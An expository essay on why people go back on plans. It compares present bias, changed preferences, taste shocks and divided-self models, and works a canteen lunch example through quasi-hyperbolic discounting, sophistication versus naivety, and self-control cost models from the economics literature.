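# Present bias or changed preferences: how to interpret a person who goes back on a plan

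## What it can mean when a person goes back on a plan

People often plan one thing and later choose another. They resolve to start saving next month and then spend that month's pay, or they buy a gym membership and don't go. A *reversal* is a later choice that contradicts what the same person planned or chose earlier for the same occasion. Economists and psychologists have studied reversals for decades, and philosophers discuss them as problems of dynamic choice. Computer scientists took up the subject later, because a program that learns what people want by observing their behavior has to interpret their reversals.

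On Monday, a woman orders a salad for Friday's lunch at the canteen, but on Friday she asks for chips instead. Suppose that chips give her 6 units of pleasure at once and reduce her health by 8 units a day later, and that the salad counts as 0. If she adds up the good and the bad regardless of when they arrive, the chips come to 6 − 8 = −2. That is worse than the salad, so Monday's order makes sense and Friday's request needs explaining.

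### Four explanations

Her values may have changed during the week, so that she now cares less about her health or more about food, and the change will last. This is *genuine preference change*. A week is a short time for it, but people do change what they want out of life, and the change has to happen at some point. On this account, Monday's order reflected values she no longer holds.

A person may also go back on a plan because she has a *present bias*, even though her values haven't changed. She gives extra weight to whatever happens now, whenever "now" is. Suppose that on Monday she plans to forgo a pleasure on Friday because it would do damage on Saturday. On Monday, both the pleasure and the damage lie in the future, so neither gets extra weight. On Friday, only the pleasure does. The bias is stable, since she has it on Monday too, but on Monday it affects what she eats for lunch that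 day and not what she plans for Friday.

Another possibility is that she was divided all along. One part of her looks ahead, another responds to the smell of frying, and the situation determines which one decides. Neither part has to change during the week for her to go back on her plan. On Monday there is no smell of frying, so the part that looks ahead chooses the order.

The remaining possibility is that something she learned or felt on Friday changed her reasons for choosing. Perhaps a blood test came back clean, the lettuce looked old, or she skipped breakfast and is very hungry. Hunger like this is a *taste shock*, a temporary change in circumstances or needs that affects what an option is worth that day. If she had foreseen the hunger on Monday, she would have ordered the chips then.

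Some apparent reversals need none of these explanations because the person has not changed her mind. The philosopher Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, describes someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. She wants wine today but none in ten days' time, because she knows she will have had some the day before. These preferences are compatible because they concern different days with different circumstances, and when the tenth day comes she will still want no wine. Similarly, a woman who wants chips this Friday and salad next Friday has not gone back on a plan.

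### Why the two choices cannot settle it

All four accounts can explain why she chooses salad on Monday and chips on Friday. If her values changed and she now counts Saturday's damage as 4 instead of 8, the chips come to 6 − 4 = 2 on Friday and she takes them. She may instead care about her health as much as ever but give half weight to anything that is not happening now. On Monday the chips and the damage are both in the future, so she halves both, gets 3 − 4 = −1, and orders the salad. On Friday she halves only the damage, gets 6 − 4 = 2, and takes the chips. If she is just very hungry on Friday and chips are worth 10 to her, the sum is 10 − 8 = 2. If she is divided, the part of her that looks ahead gets −2 on both days, but the impulsive part counts only the 6 and prevails on Friday.

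An observer who has seen only the order and the lunch cannot tell which of these accounts is correct. Even Friday's sum is the same in the first two.

Observing many people instead of one helps less than one might expect in telling present bias from changed preferences. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), about 50 percent of people chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one when choosing a week ahead. When the day came, the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again, and only about 20 percent chose the healthy snack. Many researchers have interpreted such a lopsided shift as present bias, but *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) reproduces the same figures with an imaginary population in which nobody has present bias.

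In one example, each person has an 80 percent chance of mildly preferring the unhealthy snack on the day, by 1 unit, and a 20 percent chance of feeling gorged and strongly preferring the healthy one, by 5 units. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should order the healthy snack, because the expected advantage of the unhealthy one is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 units. Suppose 38 percent of people are in that position and the other 62 percent already know how they will feel. Then 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about half, order the healthy snack in advance, but only 20 percent want it on the day. Everyone who switches changes from the healthy snack to the unhealthy one.

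The story is a little contrived, and fear of feeling gorged probably doesn't explain most of what happened in 1998. But it still shows that a time-consistent person can order a salad as a kind of insurance and then sensibly not want it.

Which account is right affects how someone should help her, whether that is a friend who collects the lunch orders or a software assistant that places them. If her values have changed, the helper should give her the chips and also change the standing order. If she is only hungry, she should get chips today and salad next Friday as before. If she has a present bias, there is at least a case for keeping to Monday's order, or for asking her on a Monday whether she would like the counter to refuse her on Fridays. Otherwise she will keep asking for chips on Fridays even though she wishes every Monday that she wouldn't. If two parts of her are in conflict, a helper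 who satisfies one overrules the other and needs some reason for taking that side.

Each wrong guess causes a different harm. If she chose chips only because she was hungry, a helper who concludes that her values have changed will go on serving her chips for months. A helper who mistakes a real change in her values for weakness will keep pressing her to eat a salad she no longer wants, believing this is the right thing to do.

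### Preference, utility and discounting

A *preference* is a ranking of options, and a *utility* is a number given to each option, with higher numbers for options the person ranks higher. The 6 and the 8 in the example are utilities. A *plan* here means a choice for a later date that the person is still free to change.

*Discounting* means giving a utility less weight because it lies in the future. The standard version, *exponential discounting*, multiplies a utility by the same factor for every period of delay. The factor, δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1, and a utility t days away is multiplied by δ^t. If δ is 0.9, a loss of 8 tomorrow counts as 7.2 today, and the same loss the day after tomorrow counts as 6.48.

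The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the formula in 1937, and *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) quotes his remark that its assumptions are arbitrary. The formula does have some natural interpretations. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) notes that it fits someone who faces the same chance of dying in every period, and that it matches a fixed interest rate. Its main attraction, though, is a property that Samuelson's successors worked out.

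### Strotz's question

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who chooses the plan that seems best to him now for using a fixed stock of goods over a number of years. Strotz then asked what happens if the man is free to reconsider the plan later: "will he abide by it or disobey it"? He assumed that the man's expectations about his future desires and means all turn out to be correct.

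Strotz concluded that a man who is free to reconsider his plan will generally disobey it. Only exponential discounting, which means discounting all future dates at a constant rate, guarantees that he will confirm the plan. Strotz called this exception the harmony case. Economists call such a person *time-consistent* because he ranks the same dated options the same way whenever he is asked.

Under a constant discount rate, the relative weight of two dates doesn't depend on when a person compares them. In Strotz's example, 1957 and 1958 matter to a man in the same proportion whether he compares them in 1956 or in 1957, so he divides his goods between them the same way on both dates. The same is true of the lunch. Because 6 is three quarters of 8, the woman wants the chips whenever a unit of utility on Saturday weighs less than three quarters of a unit on Friday. Under exponential discounting,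 that relative weight is δ on every day from Monday to Friday. On Friday the chips are worth 6 − 8δ to her, and on Monday they are worth δ⁴ × (6 − 8δ), which has the same sign. She wants salad on both days if δ is 0.9 and chips on both days if it is 0.7, in which case she would have ordered chips on Monday. So impatience alone, however strong, never makes her go back on an order.

Other ways of discounting let the relative weight change as the date approaches. Psychologists often describe people and animals with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a utility t days away gets the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. With k = 1, Friday's pleasure has a weight of 1/5 on Monday and Saturday's damage has a weight of 1/6. Saturday then weighs five sixths as much as Friday, and the person prefers the salad. By Friday the weights are 1 and 1/2, so Saturday weighs only half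 as much, and the person prefers the chips. The preference switches on Wednesday, when the ratio is exactly three quarters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) draws this as two crossing curves, one for a small, early reward and one for a larger, later reward. Its example is a woman who always means to save for her retirement but prefers one more small indulgence each time the moment to pay in approaches.

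Such a person can end up worse off than if she had never made the plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 one step later, and the benefits have a reward of 30 a step after that. Under the same hyperbolic rule, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so she joins. Once she is inside, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home with a total reward of −1, when not joining would have left her at 0. Lattimore and Hutter describe a more extreme case, an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. It can collect a reward at any time, and the reward grows a little with each step of waiting. At every step the agent plans to collect at the next one, so it never collects anything.

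Strotz's result gives the conditions under which a person is certain to be consistent, but people sometimes infer too much from it. A hyperbolic discounter will still keep many plans. For example, the woman with k = 1 would turn down chips on both Monday and Friday if they reduced her health by 20 units instead of 8.

The result also applies only where the discount depends on how far away a date is. Strotz gives the example of champagne on his birthday. If he values it highly because the day is near, its weight changes as the day approaches, but if he values it because the day is his birthday, its weight stays the same. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a person whose weights are fixed to calendar dates stays consistent, however those weights vary from one date to another.

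Finally, the person has to keep using the same rule. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, calls this *time invariance*, which means that a person makes the same choice on different dates when offered the same outcomes after the same delays. Suppose the woman discounts exponentially on both days, but with a δ of 0.9 on Monday and 0.7 by Friday. She will order salad and then ask for chips because she has become less patient. If that change lasts, it is a genuine change of preference.

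Discounting that is not exponential can by itself produce a reversal, but a reversal does not show that the discounting was not exponential. Strotz wrote that a man may drop yesterday's plan even though his tastes have not changed in any unexpected way and he has learned nothing new. He could say this because he had excluded surprises at the outset. In the case of the woman at the counter, her tastes may have changed unexpectedly, or she may have learned something new.

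### From prediction to action

To find out which account is true of her and decide what to do about it, we first need the accounts to make predictions beyond the two choices they all fit, so that somebody can test them by asking her the right further questions. Measuring the strength of her present bias comes after that, because the figure means little while hunger might explain the same lunch. The last problem is how a machine can infer her values when it may have only her behaviour to go on.

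Even knowing exactly why a person went back on a plan would not settle whether Monday's plan or Friday's request should count. Skalse and Abate observe that for someone like their gym member, there is no unambiguous sense in which one course of action is better than another. Strotz thought of a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", asked at which date such a person should be sovereign, and suspected that the question might have no answer. An assistant with an order to place by noon on Friday must still decide what to do, even if the question has no answer.

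## Working out what present bias predicts

The woman at the canteen may give extra weight to whatever happens now, but "extra weight" is too vague to predict what she would choose on a day when nobody has yet asked her. Economists therefore put a number on it. They value a course of action, from the standpoint of today, as

U = u(now) + β × [δ × u(1 period ahead) + δ² × u(2 periods ahead) + δ³ × u(3 periods ahead) + …]

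Here u is the utility of a single period and δ is the ordinary discount factor. The new number, β (beta), multiplies the utility of every future period. If β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. If β is below 1, the person has a present bias, and a lower β means a stronger bias. This model is called *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*.

Phelps and Pollak proposed this kind of discounting in 1968 to model altruism between generations. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to conflict within one person, treated as a series of selves who each control one period. He wanted to approximate the hyperbolic curve, which in its simplest form is 1/(1 + kt). Psychologists had fitted such curves to animal experiments, and the psychiatrist George Ainslie, among others, had gathered evidence that they fit people too. Hyperbolas are awkward to calculate with,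 so Laibson kept the steep first drop and made the rest of the curve exponential. In his illustration β is 0.6 and δ is 0.99, which gives weights of 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582 for the first four periods. Delaying a reward from now to the next period reduces its weight by about two fifths, and each further period of delay reduces it by 1 percent.

### The same β on Monday and on Friday

Let δ be 1, so that there is no ordinary discounting, and let the woman's β be 0.7. The chips bring pleasure of 6 and damage of 8. On Monday β reduces both, so the chips are worth 0.7 × (6 − 8) = −1.4, and she orders the salad. On Friday β reduces only the damage, so the chips are worth 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4, and she asks for them.

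On Monday β multiplies the whole sum and so cannot change its sign. On Friday it can, provided that 8β is less than 6, which means that β has to be below 0.75. A woman with a β of 0.8 has a present bias too, but she eats the salad she ordered. With ordinary discounting as well, the reversal requires βδ to be below 0.75 and δ to be above it. (If δ is also below 0.75, she orders chips on Monday and has nothing to go back on.)

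Her β was 0.7 on both days, and only the date changed between the order and the lunch. According to the economist Rubinstein, modelers usually apply the same utility function afresh from each new date, and this produces the inconsistency. The formula therefore implies, a little oddly, that a person with perfectly stable preferences keeps contradicting herself.

It also predicts what she would choose on other occasions. If someone asks her on Monday about Monday's lunch, she wants chips. If someone asks her on Friday, while she is eating her chips, what she would like next Friday, the calculation again gives 0.7 × (6 − 8) = −1.4, and she orders a salad. A woman who had come to care less about her health would order chips for next Friday as well.

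The quasi-hyperbolic formula and the true hyperbola give different predictions for Thursday. With a β of 0.7, she still wants the salad on Thursday, because the chips are still in the future. With the hyperbola and k = 1, she already prefers the chips by then. People often use the two formulas interchangeably, which is fine for many purposes, but the quasi-hyperbolic one puts the whole change of mind at the moment when the future becomes the present. Whoever applies the formula chooses how long the present lasts. If a period is a day, she wants chips from the time she wakes up on Friday, but if it is an hour, she still wants salad at breakfast.

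### Whether she sees it coming

A present-biased person's behavior also depends on what she expects herself to do later. Skalse and Abate use a gym example to distinguish three ways of planning. At the start, the full plan of joining and exercising is worth +1, but at the gym door, exercising is worth −1 and going home is worth 0.

A *naive* planner doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. She joins because the plan looks worthwhile, then goes home without exercising. A *sophisticated* planner knows that she would pay to join and then go home, so she never joins. A *resolute* planner joins and then exercises because that was the plan, even though at the door she values leaving more.

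All three women have the same values and the same discounting, but only the naive one goes back on a plan. The resolute one looks like someone without a present bias, and the sophisticated one looks like someone who doesn't care about getting fit. So the absence of reversals is poor evidence that a person has no present bias. An unexpected second chance can reveal the bias. A sophisticated woman who believes that Monday's order is final will order the salad. If the staff then let her choose again on Friday, she will take the chips, as a naive woman would.

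Skalse and Abate prove that the three ways of planning coincide when discounting is exponential, so economists who assumed exponential discounting never had to choose among them. They also show that a resolute planner may have to act differently in the same situation depending on when she reaches it. For example, if she found herself at the gym door without an earlier plan, she would prefer to go home. She exercises only because she decided to before she got there.

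Under the quasi-hyperbolic formula, with β at 0.7 and δ at 1, exercising is worth −16 + 0.7 × 30 = 5 at the gym door. The woman who gives in to chips every Friday would therefore exercise. She would go home only if her β were below 16/30, or about 0.53.

### Putting things off

Present bias applies to unpleasant things as well as pleasant ones. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005) retells an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999). In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. As April 1 approaches, they tend to change their minds and put it off. If δ is 1, this happens to anyone whose β is below 7/8, because eight hours in the future then count for less than seven hours today.

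Postponing once adds an hour of work, but a naive person can keep postponing. Suppose the return takes 7, 8, 9 or 10 hours on four successive dates, and a man has a β of 0.85. On the first date he compares 7 hours now with 0.85 × 8 = 6.8 and decides to do it next time. On the second he compares 8 with 7.65, and on the third 9 with 8.5, so he waits again both times. Each time he expects to do the work on the next date. He ends up doing it on the last date, when it takes 10 hours, three more than on the first.

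A sophisticated man with the same β reasons backward. He knows that on the third date he would put the work off until the fourth. On the second date he is therefore choosing between 8 hours now and 10 hours on the fourth date, which he weighs as 8.5, so he does the work. Because he foresees this on the first date, he postpones once and finishes in 8 hours. A resolute man who planned in February finishes in 7.

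Most people presumably know about their own weakness but underestimate it. Economists call this *partial naivety* and represent it with a second number, the β that the person expects to have in future. Even a small mistake can do harm. If the man's β is 0.85 and he believes that it will be 0.91, he expects to do the work on the third date, because 9 hours are less than 0.91 × 10. He therefore waits on the second date, but when the third date comes he waits again. He ends up working the full 10 hours, as someone with no self-knowledge would.

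Knowing about one's own present bias can also leave a person worse off. Suppose someone with a β of 0.7 has a voucher for one treat, worth 5 in the first week, 7 in the second, 9 in the third and 12 in the fourth. If she is naive, she plans to wait for the 12 but gives in during the third week and gets 9. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would give in during the third week, and that she would therefore take the 7 in the second. So in the first week she compares 5 now with 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 and uses the voucher at once.

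It is hard to believe that a person could stay completely naive over a long period. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) observe in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* that a naive person's preferences repeatedly differ from the ones he expected to have. After this had happened enough times, he would probably notice.

### A curve is not yet a reversal

The hyperbolic curve is the best-known evidence for present bias, but several other processes can produce it. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), subjects chose between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one while the experimenters varied the delays. As both delays got shorter, 34 of the 36 subjects switched to the smaller reward. This is a failure of *stationarity*, because subjects ranked the two options differently when both were near than when both were far off, although the gap between them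 was the same. A reversal in the sense used here requires the same person to face the same dated options again later, so this result isn't one. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that the literature uses "hyperbolic discounting" for both.

The distinction matters for an explanation that the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou put forward in 1998. A future reward may never arrive, and if the risk of losing it is the same in every period, a sensible person discounts it exponentially. Often, though, she doesn't know how large the risk is. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that she should then average the exponential curves for all the risks she thinks possible, which gives a roughly hyperbolic curve. Suppose a reward survives each day with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.5, and she considers the two equally likely. Its chance of surviving the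 first day is 0.7. If it lasts ten days, its chance of surviving the eleventh is about 0.9, because it is almost certainly one of the safer rewards. She is therefore much more impatient about the first day than about the eleventh, even though she has no special liking for immediate rewards.

This woman has no reason to go back on a plan. If the reward is still there on the tenth day, its chance of surviving another day is about 0.9, the same figure she used when she planned. Dasgupta and Maskin go further and argue that Sozou's account predicts the opposite of a reversal. Each day without a loss is evidence of a lower risk, so the taxpayer should be even more determined to do his return on April 1.

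There is a little direct evidence on whether people think this way. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, asked 31 students in Tokyo to choose between hypothetical sums of money now and later, and then asked how sure they were that the later money would come. The students' confidence did fall along a hyperbola, and those whose confidence fell faster tended to discount more. But the students' dislike of that uncertainty did not significantly predict how steeply they discounted, and the researchers concluded that caution could not explain discounting. The sample was small, and the students gave their probabilities just after making their choices, so some may have been justifying those choices.

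Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation does produce reversals. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and either fruit might ripen early. At first the bird does well to watch the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As the days pass and nothing ripens, the chance of early ripening shrinks, which lowers the value of watching the blackberries more because they are the better fruit. Eventually the bird should switch to the raspberries. This reversal is the right response to the fruit not having ripened, and a sensible bird would have planned to switch in that case. If evolution has turned this response into an urge, an animal or a person goes wrong by following it only where the timing of rewards differs from what is normal for them.

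### The pull of a sure thing

The present also differs from the future because only the present is certain. People tend to give disproportionate weight to outcomes that are certain, which is called the *certainty effect*, and in 2008 Halevy proposed that this could account for present bias. Suppose that any promised payment has a 1 percent chance per week of falling through. Then $100 now against $110 in four weeks is a choice between a certainty and a 96 percent chance. If both payments are moved 26 weeks into the future, the chances become 77 and 74 percent, so neither payment is certain. Someone who overvalues certainty may take the $100 in the first case and wait for the $110 in the second. Unlike Sozou's account, this one predicts real reversals, because the $100 becomes certain once the 26 weeks are over.

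The logical connection between the certainty effect and present bias is looser than Halevy first thought. A published correction, *Strotz meets Allais*, showed that a person can be more impatient about the present than about the future without showing the certainty effect. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2019), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, then worked out in full how the two are related for a person who regards only the present as certain.

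If people prefer immediate payments because they are certain, making every payment risky should weaken present bias. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2024) reviews an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma in which it did. When the payments were certain, 82 percent of subjects preferred a smaller sum now to a larger one in four weeks, but only 37 percent preferred the smaller sum when both payments were delayed by another half a year. When each payment had a 50 percent chance of being made, the figures were 39 and 33 percent, so the difference almost disappeared. However, the money was hypothetical, which is a serious weakness in a study of temptation.

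Reddinger had subjects divide several hundred tedious counting tasks between one Wednesday and the next. They chose on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, just before the work started. In experiments like this, subjects usually make many choices and the experimenter carries out one at random. With a 10 percent chance that each choice would count, Reddinger found no present bias (β was about 1.01). When subjects knew on the Wednesday that the choice they were making would count, β fell to about 0.58.

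This large difference fits Halevy's idea, but it would also fit a taste for immediate relief that is weak when the relief is unlikely. Either way, people go back on their plans, so Halevy's explanation doesn't clear them of bias as Sozou's does. It would change the advice one gives, though, because if certainty is the trouble, the woman at the canteen might stick to her salad when there was a chance that the chips would be sold out.

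### Mistakes about value

Twenty-five years after his paper on present bias, Laibson proposed with Gabaix, in *Myopia and Discounting* (2022), that a person who doesn't discount the future at all could produce the same hyperbolic curve. They assume that people have to estimate how good or bad a future event will be, and that the estimates get noisier the further away the event is. A sensible person trusts a noisier estimate less and stays closer to what is typical of such events. If the typical value is 0 and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, then on average her estimate is the true value multiplied by the hyperbolic function 1/(1 + αt), where α is the variance of the noise at one period's distance divided by the variance of the values themselves.

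With α at 1, the lunch example gives the same result as it did under hyperbolic discounting. On average, she prefers the salad on Monday and the chips on Friday, when she sees the pleasure clearly but still estimates the damage at only 4. Her Monday preference is the right one, even though she knows less then, because both estimates are too small by nearly the same proportion.

The person Gabaix and Laibson describe would not pay to have her Friday choice restricted, because she expects her later choices to be better informed and isn't afraid of her own weakness. A naive person with a present bias wouldn't pay either, so refusing to be restricted can't distinguish the two. The effect of thinking more about the choice can. If the problem is poor foresight, people should become more patient when they have more time to consider, more experience with that kind of choice, or a better picture of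 the consequences. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence for each of these effects. They also cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10 percent a second in an abstract task on a screen, but showed very little discounting when the same delays came in a task resembling foraging. It is hard to see why a real taste for immediacy would depend so much on how the task was presented.

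In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked people what $50 in twelve months was worth to them. They also asked for the value of an immediate payment of $50 "shrunk" twelve times, by 4 percent each time. The second question involves no waiting and has a correct answer, about $31. People's answers to it still followed a hyperbolic pattern. They undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic formula to these answers gave a β of 0.85, which most economists would have read as clear present bias.

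Forecasting noise can't explain that result as it stands, since there was nothing to forecast. Enke and colleagues think the difficulty is in combining an amount with a number of steps, whether or not the steps are months. In ordinary questions about delayed money, they found that people who were confident in their answers and repeated them consistently were nearly exponential discounters. They estimate that errors account for at least 90 percent of the decline in impatience at longer delays, and conclude that these errors should be corrected rather than accommodated by policy as if they were preferences.

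People still became somewhat more patient, by about 4 percentage points in annual terms, when the researchers delayed both payments by four or six months and kept the gap between them the same. With the shrunken sums, the corresponding difference went the other way, and people who doubted their answers showed the effect no more than people who didn't. For both reasons, this part does look like a present bias. But the experiments used money and food vouchers, and someone who gets $50 today doesn't have to spend it today, so the results don't show how strongly people are drawn to chips or an afternoon off.

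### Patience that varies

Chatterjee and Garrett describe a borrower whose patience changes each period, as if he drew a new discount factor at random. He knows this, and plans to spend early if he turns out to be impatient and later if he doesn't. When he spends early he is following his plan, so his preferences are time-consistent. If instead he is certain that he will be patient and then always turns out to be impatient, he behaves exactly like a naive person with a present bias.

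The interpretation affects what counts as helping the borrower. Economists who assume a present bias usually find that such borrowers consume too much too early, judged by a long-run self without the bias. But he often consumes too late when judged by the preferences Chatterjee and Garrett give him, because lenders design their contracts for the patient person he hopes to be. If his expectations are correct, a regulator who faces the same constraints as the lenders cannot make him better off.

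To find out whether the woman at the canteen has a present bias or her patience simply varies, someone could ask her on Monday what she should get on Friday if she badly wants the chips then. She will say the chips if her patience varies, but she will still say salad if she has a present bias.

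## Working out what competing selves predict, and what commitment shows

A woman who still says salad when asked on Monday may be divided rather than present-biased. To make predictions from this idea, one has to specify what each part of her wants, what power it has, and how much worse off the struggle leaves her.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, mentions people who have their jaws wired shut, and smokers who carry no cigarettes and have to beg them from others. He wrote that such a person behaves like two people, one who wants clean lungs and a long life and one who adores tobacco. The first may be in control most of the time, but the second needs to succeed only occasionally to spoil the plan. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, defined problems of self-command as cases in which a person's preferences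 at the time of action differ from her earlier ones. An ordinary change of mind also fits that definition, so a useful theory has to be more specific.

### Planner and doer

In his Nobel lecture, Richard Thaler describes a dinner for fellow economics students where he put out a large bowl of cashews. The guests quickly ate half of them, so he hid the rest in the pantry, and everyone thanked him. Then they wondered why they were pleased. A basic axiom of economics is that an extra option can't hurt, because one can always turn it down.

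Thaler and Shefrin (1977, published 1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, explained the guests' relief by treating a person as an organization made up of a *doer*, who cares only about current pleasure, and a *planner*, who wants to maximize the doer's total pleasure over time. Their aims can conflict, as an employer's and an employee's can, so at the canteen the planner wants the salad while the doer wants the chips.

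The planner has two ways to get the salad eaten. She can commit herself, which for Thaler would have meant bringing out the right number of nuts at the start, or she can make the doer feel guilty. Guilt works like a tax on pleasure, so a guilty guest eats fewer nuts and also enjoys each one less. Commitment avoids that loss, but it isn't always available and can be too rigid, so Thaler expects people to use both.

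The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining Thaler's prize, said that self-control problems stop people from carrying out their best plans even if they can work those plans out. This description separates the planner-doer model from the explanations based on noisy forecasts or faulty arithmetic. A guest who miscalculates how many nuts are good for him, for example, has no reason to be grateful when somebody removes the bowl.

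### Bargaining with later Fridays

The psychiatrist George Ainslie sees the conflict as one between the woman this Friday and the same woman on later Fridays. By her reckoning today, with a β of 0.7, chips today would leave her 0.4 better off, and chips next Friday would leave her 1.4 worse off. So every Friday she wants chips that day and salad from then on, and if she acts on that wish every week, she has chips every week.

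Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all of them do worse if everybody defects. The other players here are her own expected states of mind. She can avoid the bad outcome if she sees today's lunch as a test case for similar lunches later. Suppose she thinks that giving in today would make her more likely to give in next Friday. Then she has to weigh the 0.4 she gains today against 1.4 times the increase in likelihood, and she prefers the salad if that increase exceeds 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percentage points. If she thinks more than one later Friday is at stake, a smaller increase is enough. Ainslie calls the resulting resolutions *personal rules*. They let her keep to her plan although her β is still 0.7 and the canteen still sells chips.

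In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) suggest that one lunch can influence the next because people remember their past motives and feelings imperfectly. In March, the woman won't recall how strong the smell of frying was in February, but she will recall that she had the chips and draw conclusions about her willpower. The lapse becomes a precedent that makes later restraint harder.

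If this is right, lapses should come in runs. Hunger would produce runs only if it lasted. A changed mind would look at first like a very long run, but a woman who had broken a personal rule would still say on Monday that she wanted to go back to salad. She might also have an excuse, such as "It was my birthday", so that the lapse doesn't count against a rule about ordinary Fridays. This may be why people who have just broken a resolution are quick to find something special about the day.

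### What it costs to resist

Other economists have put a price on the effort of resisting. Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, imagine one patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of whom lives for a single period. All of them agree about how pleasant each day's outcomes are and differ only in how they regard the future. The short-run self makes the actual choice, but the long-run self can change what the short-run self wants that day, at some cost in utility to both. In the simplest version, the person chooses the option x that maximizes

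u(x) − λ × (strongest temptation available − temptation of x)

Here u(x) is the overall value of option x, as she would judge it on Monday. An option's temptation is its pull at the moment of choice, and λ (lambda) is how much value she loses for each unit of that pull she resists.

For the woman at the canteen, u is −2 for the chips and 0 for the salad. The chips' temptation is their 6 units of immediate pleasure, and the salad has no temptation. If λ is 0.4, eating the salad means resisting a temptation of 6, so the salad's value is 0 − 0.4 × 6 = −2.4. Eating the chips means resisting nothing, so their value is −2, and she takes them. On Monday neither dish is in front of her, so she has nothing to resist and orders the salad.

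Under present bias with a β of 0.7, the chips also won by 0.4. The equal margins are a coincidence, but the choices match because the two formulas are closely related. When temptation is simply immediate pleasure, the formula scores each option as (1 + λ) times its pleasure now, plus its later effects, minus an amount that is the same for every option on offer. Dividing by 1 + λ turns this into the quasi-hyperbolic formula with β equal to 1/(1 + λ), so a λ of 0.4 corresponds to a β of about 0.71. She gives in if λ is above 1/3, which corresponds to the limit of 0.75 for β.

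So no record of what she orders and what she eats, however long, can separate the two accounts. Strack and Taubinsky make a related point about experiments in which people choose in advance and then again on the day. The theory of consistent choice they test leaves out costly self-control, so data that refuted it could still come from a person whose preferences never change but who finds resisting temptation hard.

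Fudenberg and Levine apply the formula to saving. Dean (2022), in *Time Preferences*, gives the result for a person whose utility is the logarithm of what she spends. If all her wealth is within reach, she carries a share δ/(1 + (1 − δ)λ) of it over to the next period. If δ is 0.9 and λ is 0.4, she keeps about 86.5 percent, compared with 90 percent without the struggle. Fudenberg and Levine then give her a bank, where there is nothing to buy. She withdraws only what she means to spend at the nightclub, spends all of it there, and keeps her 90 percent without any effort. If she unexpectedly gets a small sum in cash at the nightclub, she spends it all, but if she gets it in her bank account, she saves most of it. They point out that present bias leads to the same predictions in this case.

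Each further unit of temptation may also be harder to resist than the one before, as in the theory that *Uphill self-control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2010) develops. Suppose resisting lowers an option's score by 0.05 times the square of the temptation the woman resists. Turning down the chips lowers the salad's score by 0.05 × 36 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 units she would lose by eating them, so she has the salad. Now the canteen adds a cake with a temptation of 10 and a u of −8. The salad then scores −0.05 × 100 = −5, while the chips score −2 − 0.05 × 16 = −2.8, because she would still be resisting the rest of the cake's pull. Adding the cake therefore makes her switch to the chips as a compromise, even though she doesn't eat the cake. With a constant λ this could not happen, since the cake would lower the scores of the salad and the chips by the same amount.

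Fudenberg and Levine also favor a rising cost of self-control, citing experiments by Shiv and Fedorikhin and by Ward and Mann. In these experiments, people found temptation harder to resist when their minds were busy with another task. The plain quasi-hyperbolic formula does not easily explain this result, because its β does not depend on how busy a person is.

In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) showed that the two-self approach's predictions were too sensitive to the timing of decisions. The predictions changed even when one added periods in which nobody did anything. This happened because the short-run self cared only about the current period, and the problem went away when they let that self look a little further ahead. Present-bias models have a similar problem with how long "now" lasts.

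### An option she would not choose

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, do without a second self. Their example is also a lunch. A woman prefers a vegetarian dish in the morning and craves a hamburger at noon. They look at how she ranks *menus* in the morning, where a menu is a set of dishes she might have to choose from later. Her preferences don't change between morning and noon. She knows from the start that lunch may be a struggle, and she takes that struggle into account when she ranks the menus.

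A menu's value is the highest score that the self-control formula gives any dish on it. A counter that sells only salad is worth 0 to the woman at the canteen, and a counter that sells only chips is worth −2. If λ is 0.4, a counter with both is also worth −2, because she knows she would give in. If λ is 0.2, resisting the chips lowers the salad's score by only 1.2, so she would eat the salad and the counter with both is worth −1.2.

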